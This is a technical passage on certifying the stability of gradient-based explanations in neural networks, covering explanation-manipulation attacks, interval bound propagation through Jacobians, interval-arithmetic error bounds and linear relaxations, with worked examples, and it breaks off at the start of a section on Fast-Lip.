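# Jacobian bounds for certifying the stability of gradient-based explanations

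## Gradient explanations and what a stability certificate must show

A neural network that classifies images takes in a list of pixel values, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores don't show which features of the input mattered, which a doctor or a loan officer who has to act on them will often want to know. Gradient-based explanations rank the features by importance. The *input gradient* of a score is the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to the input features, so its $i$-th entry is the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A feature counts as important if its entry is far from zero. Computing the whole vector takes one backward pass through the network.

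A gradient explanation describes the network only at a single point, so a tiny change to the input can completely reorder the features by importance without changing the prediction. Jacobian bounding methods compute a guaranteed range for every derivative over a region of inputs. If the ranges are narrow enough, they prove that no input in the region has a very different explanation.

Baehrens and colleagues proposed the gradient as an explanation of single classifications in 2010. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought it to deep image networks as the *saliency map*, a picture that highlights the areas of an image that matter for a given class. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, work with a normalised version,

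$$I_j(x) = \frac{|\partial S/\partial x_j|}{\sum_i |\partial S/\partial x_i|},$$

where $S$ is the score of the predicted class before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Dividing by the sum leaves only the relative importance of the features.

Several other explanations also use the input gradient. *Gradient × input* multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of its feature, which for a linear model gives the exact contribution of that feature. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input $\bar{x}$ to $x$ and multiplies each entry by the change in its feature. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. A guaranteed range for the input gradient carries over to each of these explanations, provided it holds at every input where the explanation uses the gradient. For integrated gradients, it must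 hold along the whole line from $\bar{x}$ to $x$, which usually requires covering a much larger region than a small neighbourhood of $x$.

### Moving the explanation without moving the prediction

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how far an attacker can push this. They take an image $x$ and an arbitrary target explanation $h^t$, and search by gradient descent for a perturbed image $x_{\text{adv}}$ that minimises

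$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2 .$$

Here $h$ is the explanation and $g$ is the network's output. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, the second penalizes changes in the output, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them.

The descent needs the derivative of the explanation, which for a gradient explanation is a second derivative of the network. Most of these networks use the ReLU activation function, $\max(z, 0)$, whose slope is 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$, so the second derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore ran the search on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU. Softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, is a smooth function that stays very close to ReLU when $\beta$ is large. They then tested the finished image on the original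 ReLU network.

They attacked VGG-16, a pre-trained image classifier, with 100 randomly selected images for each of six explanation methods. In every run they drew two images from the ImageNet test set, one to supply the target explanation and one to perturb. After a few thousand steps, the perturbed image was still very similar to the original, but its explanation closely resembled the target. For instance, a picture of a dog had the explanation map of a cat. The predicted class stayed the same in every example, and the median change in the output was on the order of $10^{-3}$. The attack gave comparable results on three other architectures and also worked on CIFAR-10 images.

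Random noise can change explanations substantially, even without an attacker. As a baseline for their attacks, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted every pixel by plus or minus 8 (presumably on the usual 0–255 scale) in 512 correctly classified ImageNet images. The predicted labels did not change, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three feature-importance methods they compared.

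Ghorbani and colleagues argue that when a perturbation changes a saliency map, the network's sensitivity has changed and the explanation method is not broken. They seem right, because the map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the perturbed one. The input gradient is perpendicular to the surface of inputs that share the same score, so an attacker can move along that surface without changing the score, and the gradient changes direction quickly wherever the surface bends sharply. A linear model $S = w^\top x$ has a flat surface and the same gradient $w$ at every input, so no perturbation can change its explanation. A certificate of stability is thus a claim about the network over a region, and proving it means locating the places where the network stops being linear.

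### Where a ReLU network's gradient can vary

A feedforward ReLU network alternates two steps. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ and adds a bias vector, which gives each neuron a *pre-activation*, the number that enters its activation function. Then ReLU acts on each pre-activation separately. The *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs, follows from the chain rule. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, write it for a network of $H$ layers as

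$$\nabla f(x) = W^{(H)}\,\Sigma^{(H-1)}\,W^{(H-1)} \cdots W^{(2)}\,\Sigma^{(1)}\,W^{(1)},$$

where $\Sigma^{(l)}$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of each activation in layer $l$. Each row of the product is the input gradient of one output.

Zhang and colleagues point out that all the uncertainty in the Jacobian comes from the slopes, because the weight matrices are the same for every input. With ReLU, most of that uncertainty may disappear. If the lower and upper limits on a neuron's pre-activation over the region are both positive, its slope is 1 throughout, and if both are negative, its slope is 0 throughout. Only an *unstable neuron*, one whose pre-activation can take either sign in the region, has a slope that can change. (With sigmoid and other smooth activations, slopes vary continuously, so every neuron adds some uncertainty.) A region with $k$ unstable neurons allows at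 most $2^k$ patterns of slopes, and hence at most $2^k$ different Jacobians away from the kinks.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to see all of this. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and consider every input within 0.2 of the point $(1, 0.9)$ in each coordinate. The pre-activation $x_1 + 2x_2$ stays between 2.2 and 3.4, so its neuron is stable with slope 1. The other pre-activation, $x_1 - x_2$, ranges from $-0.3$ to $0.5$, so its neuron is unstable. Writing $s$ for the unknown slope, the product formula gives

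$$\nabla f = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & s\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = (1 + 3s,\; 2 - 3s).$$

At $(1, 0.9)$ the neuron is on and the gradient is $(4, -1)$, so the first feature has the larger effect and increasing the second lowers the score. At $(1, 1.05)$ the neuron is off and the gradient is $(1, 2)$, so the second feature has the larger effect and increasing it raises the score. The score is 3.1 at both points, so this is a small example of a successful attack that changes the explanation without changing the output.

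At inputs with $x_1 = x_2$, the pre-activation is zero and ReLU has a kink, so the ordinary derivative does not exist. The usual replacement is the *Clarke Jacobian*, which Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, define as the convex hull of all limits of Jacobians at nearby points where the function is differentiable. For a single ReLU, the Clarke gradient is $\{0\}$ for negative inputs, $\{1\}$ for positive inputs and the interval $[0, 1]$ at zero. In the small network above, the Clarke Jacobian at a kink is the line segment of vectors $(1+3s, 2-3s)$ with $s$ between 0 and 1. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, build it for a whole network by the same chain rule, letting each slope at a kink take any value in $[0,1]$.

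At a differentiable point, the Clarke Jacobian contains only the ordinary Jacobian, and *LipBaB* (2021) concludes from this that a search for the largest Jacobian norm can ignore non-differentiable points. Bounds on individual entries can ignore them too, because an interval that contains the derivative at every differentiable point of an open region also contains the limits and averages of those derivatives.

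The chain rule can give the wrong derivative at kinks. Jordan and Dimakis give the example $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$ and so has derivative 1 everywhere. The deep-learning library PyTorch assigns ReLU the slope 0 at zero and returns a derivative of 2 there. This happens because two neurons have their kink at the same point of a one-dimensional input. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the chain rule with free slopes gives exactly the Clarke Jacobian for networks in *general position*, which rules out such coincidences, and that the exceptions have measure zero among all possible weights. Even for an exception, a bounding method still gives valid bounds, though they may be looser. In the example, letting both slopes range over $[0,1]$ yields the interval $[0, 2]$, which is too wide but contains the true value.

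### What the certificate asserts

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, turned stability into a condition that one can check entry by entry. Fix a network, an input $x$, a set $T$ of inputs around it (typically a box $[x-\epsilon, x+\epsilon]$) and a vector $\delta$ with one tolerance per feature. The explanation is *δ-input-robust* if, for every feature $i$,

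$$\left|\,\max_{x' \in T} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x'_i} - \min_{x' \in T} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x'_i}\,\right| \le \delta_i .$$

The function $\mathcal{L}$ can be the loss or simply the score of the predicted class. The difference inside the bars is the *width* of the $i$-th entry, and the lower and upper limits for all the entries together form a *gradient box*. In the two-neuron example the box is $[1,4] \times [-1,2]$ and both widths are 3, so the explanation is δ-input-robust for $\delta = (3,3)$ and for no smaller tolerance in either feature. (Wicker and colleagues have a parallel definition for small changes to the weights instead of the input.)

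The definition compares the extremes of each gradient entry over the region with each other. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) instead compares each gradient in the region with the one at the centre, so its tolerance of $\delta$ allows a width of up to $2\delta$. The definition also treats features one at a time, although the entries of a real gradient vary together. In the example they always sum to 3, yet the box contains $(4, 2)$, a gradient that no input in the region has. Wicker and colleagues call the box the reachable set of explanations, which is slightly loose because it contains unreachable explanations as well as all the reachable ones.

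Finding the exact minimum and maximum is hard for all but small networks, so most methods compute a lower limit that may be too low and an upper limit that may be too high. The simplest way is to pass intervals forwards and then backwards through the network. A bound is *sound* if no input in the region can violate it. If the bounds are sound and the computed widths are within the tolerance, the true widths are too, and the certificate is valid. If the computed widths are too large, the result is inconclusive, because the explanation may be unstable or the bounds may be loose. A *complete* method decides every case correctly if it has enough time. Wicker and colleagues describe their interval bounds as sound but not complete.

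A successful attack proves instability by finding two inputs with different explanations. A failed attack proves very little, because it covers only the inputs that the search visited. For example, plain gradient descent on the explanation of a ReLU network gets a zero derivative at almost every input, as described above, so an attacker who used it might conclude that the explanation could not be changed. The softplus substitution shows that the same network is vulnerable. Wicker and colleagues make the general point with the history of attacks on predictions, where researchers repeatedly tailored new attacks to defences that had withstood every earlier one, and broke them. A sound bound covers every input in the region, so it does not depend on the attacker's skill.

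This leaves a gap between the strongest known attack and the best available bound. Wicker and colleagues could not certify a normally trained network on chest X-rays from the PneumoniaMNIST benchmark, even though it resisted their attacks impressively. It is unclear from this experiment whether the network's explanations are stable there and the interval bounds are too wide to prove it, or whether a better attack exists.

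### Gradient size and gradient change

Many of the methods for bounding Jacobians were developed to bound the *local Lipschitz constant*, the largest rate at which the output can change between any two inputs in a region. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for an open region, this constant equals the largest norm of any element of the Clarke Jacobian over the region. It therefore measures how large the gradient can get rather than how much the gradient can change, though the two are easy to confuse.

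Take $f(x) = 100x$. Its gradient is 100 everywhere, so the Lipschitz constant is large and the explanation is perfectly stable. Now take $f(x) = |x|$. Its gradient never exceeds 1 in size, but it jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at zero, which reverses the explanation. All that a Lipschitz constant $L$ yields is the triangle inequality,

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le \|\nabla f(x)\| + \|\nabla f(y)\| \le 2L .$$

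The limit of $2L$ is exact for $|x|$, where the gradient changes by $2 = 2L$. For $100x$, it allows a change of 200 when the true change is zero. In the two-neuron network, with perturbations measured by the largest change to any coordinate, $L$ is the largest sum of absolute entries, $4 + 1 = 5$. The limit is then 10, while the true change is 6 in the same norm. A useful stability proof for networks with large gradients needs both the lower and the upper limit of each entry, because only subtracting one from the other can cancel the part of the gradient that stays fixed.

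In a smooth network, how fast a gradient explanation changes depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) shows that the explanation can change between two inputs by at most the largest Hessian norm times the length of a path between them. The Hessian can be large even when the gradient is bounded. The paper reports that softplus has slope at most 1 for every $\beta$, while its second derivative can reach $\beta/4$, which grows without limit as softplus approaches ReLU.

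A recent paper by Ghitu and colleagues makes this mistake in the theoretical argument for its training method. It assumes a bound on the gradient's norm throughout a ball and infers that the Hessian norm obeys the same bound. Softplus with $\beta = 100$ is a counterexample, since its slope is below 1 but its second derivative at zero is 25. The error probably doesn't affect the paper's conclusion. The method is meant to limit how much the output depends on irrelevant features, and a bound on the gradient is enough for that. Training also pushes the gradient entries for those features towards zero. Two gradients can differ by at most twice the bound on their norm, so a small bound leaves these entries little room to change. This argument doesn't help with features that ought to matter, because their gradients ought to be large.

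The same distinction explains why a certified prediction can come with an uncertified explanation. A standard way to certify a prediction, which Zhang and colleagues use, needs two ingredients: the margin by which the winning class $y$ leads each rival $j$, and a Lipschitz constant $L_j$ for that margin within radius $R$. The prediction cannot change under any perturbation smaller than

$$\min\left\{R,\; \min_{j \ne y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j}\right\}.$$

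This formula does not restrict how the gradient behaves while the margin stays positive. If the two-neuron network has a rival class whose score is always 0, then at $(1, 0.9)$ the margin is 3.1 and $L$ is 5, so the ratio is 0.62, well above the region's radius of 0.2. The certificate therefore guarantees the prediction throughout the region, including at the point where the two features swap places.

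In real networks, the stability of predictions and the stability of explanations are related, but one does not guarantee the other. Ghorbani and colleagues show that for a single layer of weights followed by a nonlinearity, the perturbation that most disturbs the explanation also most disturbs the prediction, but that this need not hold once a second layer is added. Wicker and colleagues compared training methods by averaging the gradient widths over 100 test images. Standard training gave an average width of 10.199. Training for certified predictions made the explanations considerably more stable, but the average width was still two orders of magnitude larger than with training that targets the gradient widths themselves. Their method computes upper limits on the widths, so part of that gap may come from loose bounds rather than actual changes in the gradient.

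## Interval bounds on the input gradient

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) computes a gradient box by running the forward and backward passes with intervals in place of numbers. It keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity in the network, and each arithmetic operation returns an interval wide enough to contain every possible result. Verification researchers had already used IBP to bound a network's outputs. Wicker and colleagues extended it to the backward pass, which gave, to their knowledge, the first formal certificate of explanation stability for general neural networks.

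### From an input box to a gradient box

The method starts from a box of inputs $[x-\epsilon, x+\epsilon]$. The radius $\epsilon$ has one entry per feature, so features can vary by different amounts or stay fixed. Ghitu and colleagues, for example, vary only the features that an annotation marks as irrelevant.

The forward pass comes first. Let $z^{(k)}$ be the outputs of layer $k$, with $z^{(0)} = x$, and let $\zeta^{(k)}$ be its pre-activations, so that

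$$\zeta^{(k)} = W^{(k)} z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad z^{(k)} = \sigma(\zeta^{(k)}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. A pre-activation is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. Write $W_+$ for the matrix that keeps the positive entries of $W$ and has zeros elsewhere, and $W_-$ for the one that keeps the negative entries. With a line below or above a symbol for its lower or upper limit, the pre-activations of layer $k$ lie between

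$$\underline{\zeta}^{(k)} = W_+^{(k)}\,\underline{z}^{(k-1)} + W_-^{(k)}\,\overline{z}^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad \overline{\zeta}^{(k)} = W_+^{(k)}\,\overline{z}^{(k-1)} + W_-^{(k)}\,\underline{z}^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)} .$$

*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) gives this closed form for ReLU networks. If the activation function never decreases, applying it to the two limits gives the limits of $z^{(k)}$, which are then used to compute the next layer's limits. In the first layer, each neuron's interval is exact, because the input features vary independently within the box. From the second layer on, the intervals can be too wide, because the neurons that feed a layer all depend on the same input and usually can't reach their extremes together.

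The pre-activation intervals then give an interval for every slope. For ReLU, the interval is $[0,1]$ if the neuron is unstable and a single number otherwise.

The backward pass carries derivatives from the output to the input. Let $g^{(k)}$ be the vector of derivatives of the explained score with respect to the outputs of layer $k$. At the last hidden layer, $g$ is simply the row of output weights for that class, which does not depend on the input. Each step back multiplies by the slopes and then by the transposed weight matrix:

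$$g^{(k-1)} = \left(W^{(k)}\right)^{\top}\left(\sigma'(\zeta^{(k)}) \odot g^{(k)}\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Both factors inside the brackets are intervals. The product of a number in $[a,b]$ and a number in $[c,d]$ takes its extreme values at the ends of the two intervals, so the smallest and the largest of $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$ are its exact limits. This is the *four-corner rule*. For ReLU it becomes very simple: a neuron that is always on leaves the incoming interval unchanged, one that is always off replaces it with zero, and an unstable neuron stretches it just far enough to include zero. Multiplying by the weights then works as in the forward pass, with $W_+$ and $W_-$. After the last step, $g^{(0)}$ is the gradient box.

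If the explanation uses the loss instead of a score, the starting vector also varies over the region. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the vector's entry for class $j$ is the predicted probability of $j$, minus 1 if $j$ is the correct class. That probability is lowest when the score of $j$ is at its lower limit and all other scores are at their upper limits.

The backward-pass formulas printed in Wicker and colleagues' paper need correcting before they are implemented. The paper computes the lower limit with a function called MaxMul, which returns the largest of four products, and the upper limit with MinMul, which returns the smallest. The two names must be the wrong way round, because the text right after the formulas requires the lower limit to lie below the true minimum, and as printed, no interval could have a positive width.

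The definition of MaxMul has a second error. It takes $A$ and $B$ as the ends of one interval and $C$ and $D$ as the ends of the other, but lists the products as $AB$, $AD$, $BC$ and $BD$. The first should be $AC$, since $AB$ multiplies two ends of the same interval. This error would make the bounds unsound. For two intervals $[1,3]$, the largest product on the printed list is 3, but the true maximum is 9. The formulas also show an entry-by-entry product where the dimensions require a matrix product, which Ghitu and colleagues correct in their restatement. None of these errors affects the idea behind the method, and the widths in the paper's experiments are positive, so the code presumably had the limits in the right order.

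### Which networks the method covers

Wicker and colleagues assume that every activation function is monotonic and every layer is affine, meaning it multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Fully connected and convolutional layers are both affine.

In the forward pass, a monotonic activation function can be bounded by evaluating it at the two ends of the pre-activation range. The backward pass requires bounds on the function's slope, which can rise and then fall even when the function is monotonic. The slope of the sigmoid function, for instance, peaks at 0.25 when the pre-activation is zero. If the pre-activation ranges from $-1$ to $2$, the slopes at the ends are about 0.197 and 0.105, so an interval between those two values would exclude the peak and make the certificate invalid. The ends are enough for ReLU and softplus because their slopes never decrease. For activation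 functions that are not monotonic, Wicker and colleagues suggest dividing the range at every local maximum and minimum and evaluating the function at those points as well as the ends. The same method bounds the slope if the range is divided at the slope's own local maxima and minima.

The original method does not handle pooling or batch normalization, which many image networks use. Average pooling and batch normalization look easy to add, since average pooling is linear and batch normalization after training is a fixed affine map that can be merged into a neighbouring affine layer. Max pooling outputs the largest of several values, so its derivative with respect to each value is 1 if that value is the largest and 0 otherwise. When the intervals do not determine which value is largest, a method could use $[0,1]$ for the derivative, as it would for an unstable ReLU.

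### A network worked by hand

A small network with one input and two hidden layers shows where intervals succeed and where they fail. Let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \quad f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1 + 2h_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - h_1 - h_2).$$

Since $h_1 + h_2 = |x|$, one neuron has pre-activation $3-|x|$ and the other has $2|x|-1$. For inputs between $-1$ and $1$, the former is always on, while the latter is on only if $|x|$ exceeds $0.5$. The true derivative is therefore $-1$ for $x$ between $0$ and $0.5$ and $1$ for $x$ between $0.5$ and $1$, with the signs reversed for negative $x$.

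The first region contains the inputs within 0.1 of $x = 0.75$, from 0.65 to 0.85. Throughout this region, the neuron $h_1$ is on and $h_2$ is off. In the second layer, $2h_1+2h_2-1$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and $3-h_1-h_2$ lies between 2.15 and 2.35, so both neurons are on. In the backward pass, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $h_1$ is $2 - 1 = 1$, and $h_2$ contributes nothing because its slope is 0. The gradient box is $[1,1]$, so the derivative is exactly 1 throughout the region.

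With a radius of 0.3, the inputs run from 0.45 to 1.05. The first layer is still stable, but $2h_1+2h_2-1$ now ranges from $-0.1$ to $1.1$, so its slope $s$ can be anything in $[0,1]$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $h_1$ becomes $2s-1$, and the gradient box is $[-1,1]$. This box is as narrow as possible, because the derivative is $-1$ at 0.48 and $1$ at 0.9. The certificate therefore correctly fails for any tolerance below 2.

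Over all of $[-1,1]$, the intervals are too wide. Both first-layer neurons are now unstable, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie in $[0,1]$, and $2h_1+2h_2-1$ gets the interval $[-1,3]$ although it never exceeds 1. The extra width doesn't matter here, because that neuron is unstable either way and the method still correctly classifies $3-h_1-h_2$ as always on. But if the 3 were 1.5, the second neuron's interval would be $[-0.5, 1.5]$, and the method would treat it as unstable even though its true range is $[0.5, 1.5]$.

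The damage happens in the backward pass. The derivatives of $f$ with respect to $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie in $[-1,1]$, and multiplying by slopes in $[0,1]$ leaves both intervals unchanged. The first layer has weights 1 and $-1$, so the last step subtracts one interval from the other:

$$[-1,1] - [-1,1] = [-2,2].$$

The true values are only $-1$ and $1$, so the true width is 2, while the computed width is 4. With a tolerance of 3, the explanation is stable, but the method cannot prove it.

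The reason is that the two derivatives are the same number, $2s-1$. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the slopes of the first-layer neurons, the exact derivative of the network is

$$s_1(2s-1) - s_2(2s-1) = (2s-1)(s_1 - s_2),$$

which stays within $[-1,1]$ for any slopes between 0 and 1. To reach 2, the interval calculation has to let $2s-1$ be $1$ in the first term and $-1$ in the second. It also has to let both first-layer neurons be on at once, when in fact one is on only if the other is off. Keeping track of either relation would be enough to recover $[-1,1]$, but an interval is just a pair of numbers and has no place to store one. Linear bounds, which describe a quantity as a function of others, can preserve some of these relations.

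### Multiplying interval matrices

Each multiplication in this example was exact, because the four-corner rule is exact for a single product. For products of large matrices, though, the rule is awkward. Each entry of the result is a sum of many products, and the rule has to find a minimum and a maximum for every one of them before it can add them up, so it can't use the fast matrix multiplication routines that computers have. Wicker and colleagues use a different rule, which represents an interval by its centre and its radius (half its width). For an interval matrix with limits $A^L$ and $A^U$, these are

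$$A^\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(A^L + A^U), \qquad A^r = \tfrac{1}{2}(A^U - A^L).$$

Any matrix in the interval is then $A^\mu + E$, where no entry of $E$ is larger in size than the matching entry of $A^r$. Multiplying it by a second matrix $B^\mu + F$ gives $A^\mu B^\mu + A^\mu F + E B^\mu + EF$. If each of the last three terms takes its worst possible value, every entry of the product lies within

$$A^\mu B^\mu \;\pm\; \left(|A^\mu|\,B^r + A^r\,|B^\mu| + A^r B^r\right).$$

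This requires only ordinary matrix products, and it is always sound. It can be too wide because the three error terms cannot always reach their worst values together. Two positive intervals with centres $a, b$ and radii $\alpha, \beta$ have the smallest product

$$(a-\alpha)(b-\beta) = ab - a\beta - \alpha b + \alpha\beta ,$$

but the rule subtracts the last term instead of adding it. Its lower limit is therefore too low by $2\alpha\beta$, while its upper limit is correct. For $[1,3]\times[1,3]$, the centre is 4 and the radius is $2+2+1 = 5$, so the rule returns $[-1,9]$ when the true range is $[1,9]$.

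This contradicts the claim in the appendix of Wicker and colleagues that the rule is exact except when one interval is centred at zero and the other is not. Neither factor in $[1,3]\times[1,3]$ is centred at zero, yet the result is not exact. The rule is exact in the case they exclude. For $[-1,1]\times[1,3]$, it gives centre 0 and radius $0 + 2 + 1 = 3$, which is the true range $[-3,3]$. Nguyen (2010) explains why in *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication*. If one factor is centred at zero, so is the product, and its radius is that factor's radius times the largest absolute value in the other.

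The correct condition follows from the case analysis in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic* (Rump, 1999). The rule is exact for a single product if at least one factor is centred at zero or is a single number, and it is too wide otherwise. The appendix is wrong only about how tight the rule is, so certificates that rely on the rule remain valid.

Rump also proved how bad the rule can get. The computed radius is never more than 1.5 times the true one, and this limit applies to each entry of a matrix product as well as to single numbers. The exact factor depends on how wide the intervals are relative to their centres. Let $e$ be the radius of the first interval divided by the absolute value of its centre, or 1 if the interval contains zero, and let $f$ be the same for the second. The overestimate is then at most

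$$1 + \frac{ef}{e+f} .$$

If each interval's radius is 1% of its centre, this is 1.005, so the loss is negligible. It reaches 1.5 only if both $e$ and $f$ are 1.

| Product | True range (four-corner rule) | Centre-and-radius rule | Ratio of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1,1]\times[1,3]$ | $[-3,3]$ | $[-3,3]$ | 1 |
| $[1,3]\times[1,3]$ | $[1,9]$ | $[-1,9]$ | 1.25 |
| $[0,1]\times[1,3]$ | $[0,3]$ | $[-1,3]$ | 1.33 |
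| $[0,2]\times[0,4]$ | $[0,8]$ | $[-4,8]$ | 1.5 |

The product $[0,1]\times[1,3]$ matters most for explanations, because $[0,1]$ is the slope of an unstable ReLU neuron. An interval with an endpoint at zero has $e = 1$, so these slopes fall at the unfavourable end of Rump's formula. Suppose that a feature affects the score only through one unstable neuron, with weight 1, and that the derivative backpropagated to the neuron's output lies in $[1,3]$. The true derivative with respect to the feature lies in $[0,3]$, so increasing the feature can never lower the score. The centre-and-radius rule returns $[-1,3]$, so the certificate cannot establish whether the feature counts for or against the class.

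Rump reports that in numerical experiments the factor of 1.5 does not compound over successive operations, and that the results are usually about as narrow as with the four-corner rule. He also warns that the centre-and-radius form does worse when a calculation has many operations on very wide intervals, as in a network with many unstable neurons. For example, the true product of any number of $[0,1]$ slopes is $[0,1]$, but the centre-and-radius rule returns $[-0.5,1]$ for two slopes, $[-0.75,1]$ for three and $[-0.875,1]$ for four. The overestimate passes 1.5 but stays below 2, rather than growing as $1.5^n$.

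When only the input varies, none of this loss is necessary. The weights are then single numbers, so multiplying by them is exact under either rule. The only products of two intervals are between the slopes and the incoming derivatives, and because these are entry-by-entry products of vectors, the four-corner rule takes little computation. Ghitu and colleagues use four corners for entry-by-entry products and Rump's method for matrix products. Wicker and colleagues prefer the centre-and-radius rule during training, because the four-corner rule's element-wise minima and maxima make the bound harder to optimise, and they expect only marginal gains from switching to four corners at test time. The gain may be marginal on average, but it is more than marginal when it recovers the sign of a feature's influence.

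If both matrices are intervals, Nguyen's method offers a compromise between speed and tightness. It splits each interval in one matrix into a part centred at zero and a part without zero in its interior. For example, $[-1,3]$ becomes $[-1,1] + [0,2]$. It then multiplies each part by the other matrix exactly and adds the results. This takes nine ordinary matrix products, compared with four for Rump's method, and lowers the worst overestimate from 1.5 to 1.18. Intervals such as $[0,1]$ need no splitting, so products with ReLU slopes are exact.

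Rump and Nguyen also account for rounding, which the formulas of Wicker and colleagues leave out. A computer stores numbers to limited precision, so a calculated lower limit can be slightly above the true one. To keep the bound sound, the program must round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The errors are usually tiny compared with the interval widths, but a result such as "exactly 1" is strictly proven only in exact arithmetic.

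### Certifying against changes to the model

An explanation can also change because someone has altered the network. Attacks of this kind modify the weights so that the explanations become misleading for many inputs at once while the predictions stay accurate, for instance to hide that a model relies on a protected attribute such as gender. To cover them, Wicker and colleagues put an interval around every weight,

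$$\left[\,W - \gamma|W|,\; W + \gamma|W|\,\right],$$

so that $\gamma = 0.025$ allows each weight to change by 2.5% of its value. They then run the same forward and backward passes. The result is a gradient box that contains the explanation of every network in the range, and it can cover a box of inputs at the same time. This is where the matrix rule is really needed, since the weights and the quantities they multiply are now both intervals.

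The function $f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ has derivative 6 at $x = 1$. If each weight can change by up to 10%, the inner weight lies in $[1.8, 2.2]$ and the outer one in $[2.7, 3.3]$. The neuron is active for all weights in these ranges, so the derivative is the product of the two weights. The four-corner rule bounds it by $[4.86, 7.26]$, and the centre-and-radius rule gives $[4.74, 7.26]$. A 10% change in the weights can therefore change the derivative by up to 21%, and each further layer would compound the change.

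Networks in which large contributions cancel are much more sensitive. Suppose two hidden neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the output weights are 100 and $-99$. For positive $x$, the derivative is 1. If only the output weights change, each by up to 2.5%, the derivative can be anything from $-3.975$ to $5.975$. These limits are exact, so a small change to the model can reverse this explanation, and a tighter bounding method would not rule that out.

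Unlike input changes, weight changes always give a nonzero gradient entry an interval of nonzero width. Multiplying all the output weights by $1 + \gamma$ or $1 - \gamma$ stays within the allowed range and multiplies the gradient of the score by the same factor. Each entry's interval is therefore at least $2\gamma$ times as wide as the entry's absolute value, which is 5% for $\gamma = 0.025$. This holds even for a linear model, whose explanation does not depend on the input.

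Wicker and colleagues tested weight certificates on small medical images from the DermaMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST benchmarks, with a simulated attacker that tries to move the explanation into a corner of the image. Networks trained with 1% intervals around the weights could be certified against weight changes of 2.5%, while networks trained in other ways had almost no certificates. Wicker and colleagues note that the guarantee ends at 2.5%, and that some network outside that range will always have a corrupted explanation.

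An attacker who can rewrite the model has no obvious reason to limit the changes to 2.5%. The certificate is more useful for changes that have a natural limit, such as storing the weights at lower precision, as long as every weight stays inside its interval. Because the intervals are relative, a weight of exactly zero has an interval of zero width, so the certificate doesn't cover adding even a tiny connection between neurons that had none.

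## Linear bounds on the Jacobian

A *linear relaxation* bounds a nonlinear step above and below by linear functions of its input, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel. Verification researchers first applied linear bounds to network outputs, then extended them to derivatives between 2018 and 2022. Their methods for local Lipschitz constants also yield a gradient box, because they bound every entry of the Jacobian along the way.

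### Fast-Lip and the sign rule

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presents two methods for proving that small perturbations cannot change a prediction. One of them, Fast-Lip, does this by bounding the gradient. It first works forward through the network to find the range of every pre-activation, then uses those ranges to bound the derivatives.

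The forward part encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. If the pre-activation $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

The upper line joins the values of ReLU at the two ends of the range, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. To find an upper bound on a later pre-activation, the method replaces each neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if it is negative. It repeats this layer by layer back to the input, which leaves a linear function $a^\top x + c$ whose maximum over a box of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$ is $a^\top x_0 + c + \epsilon\|a\|_1$. Each layer's lines depend on its pre-activation ranges, so the method has to compute these ranges from the first layer to the last.

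The hand-worked network from the previous section had first-layer neurons $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and the output

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1 + 2h_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - h_1 - h_2).$$

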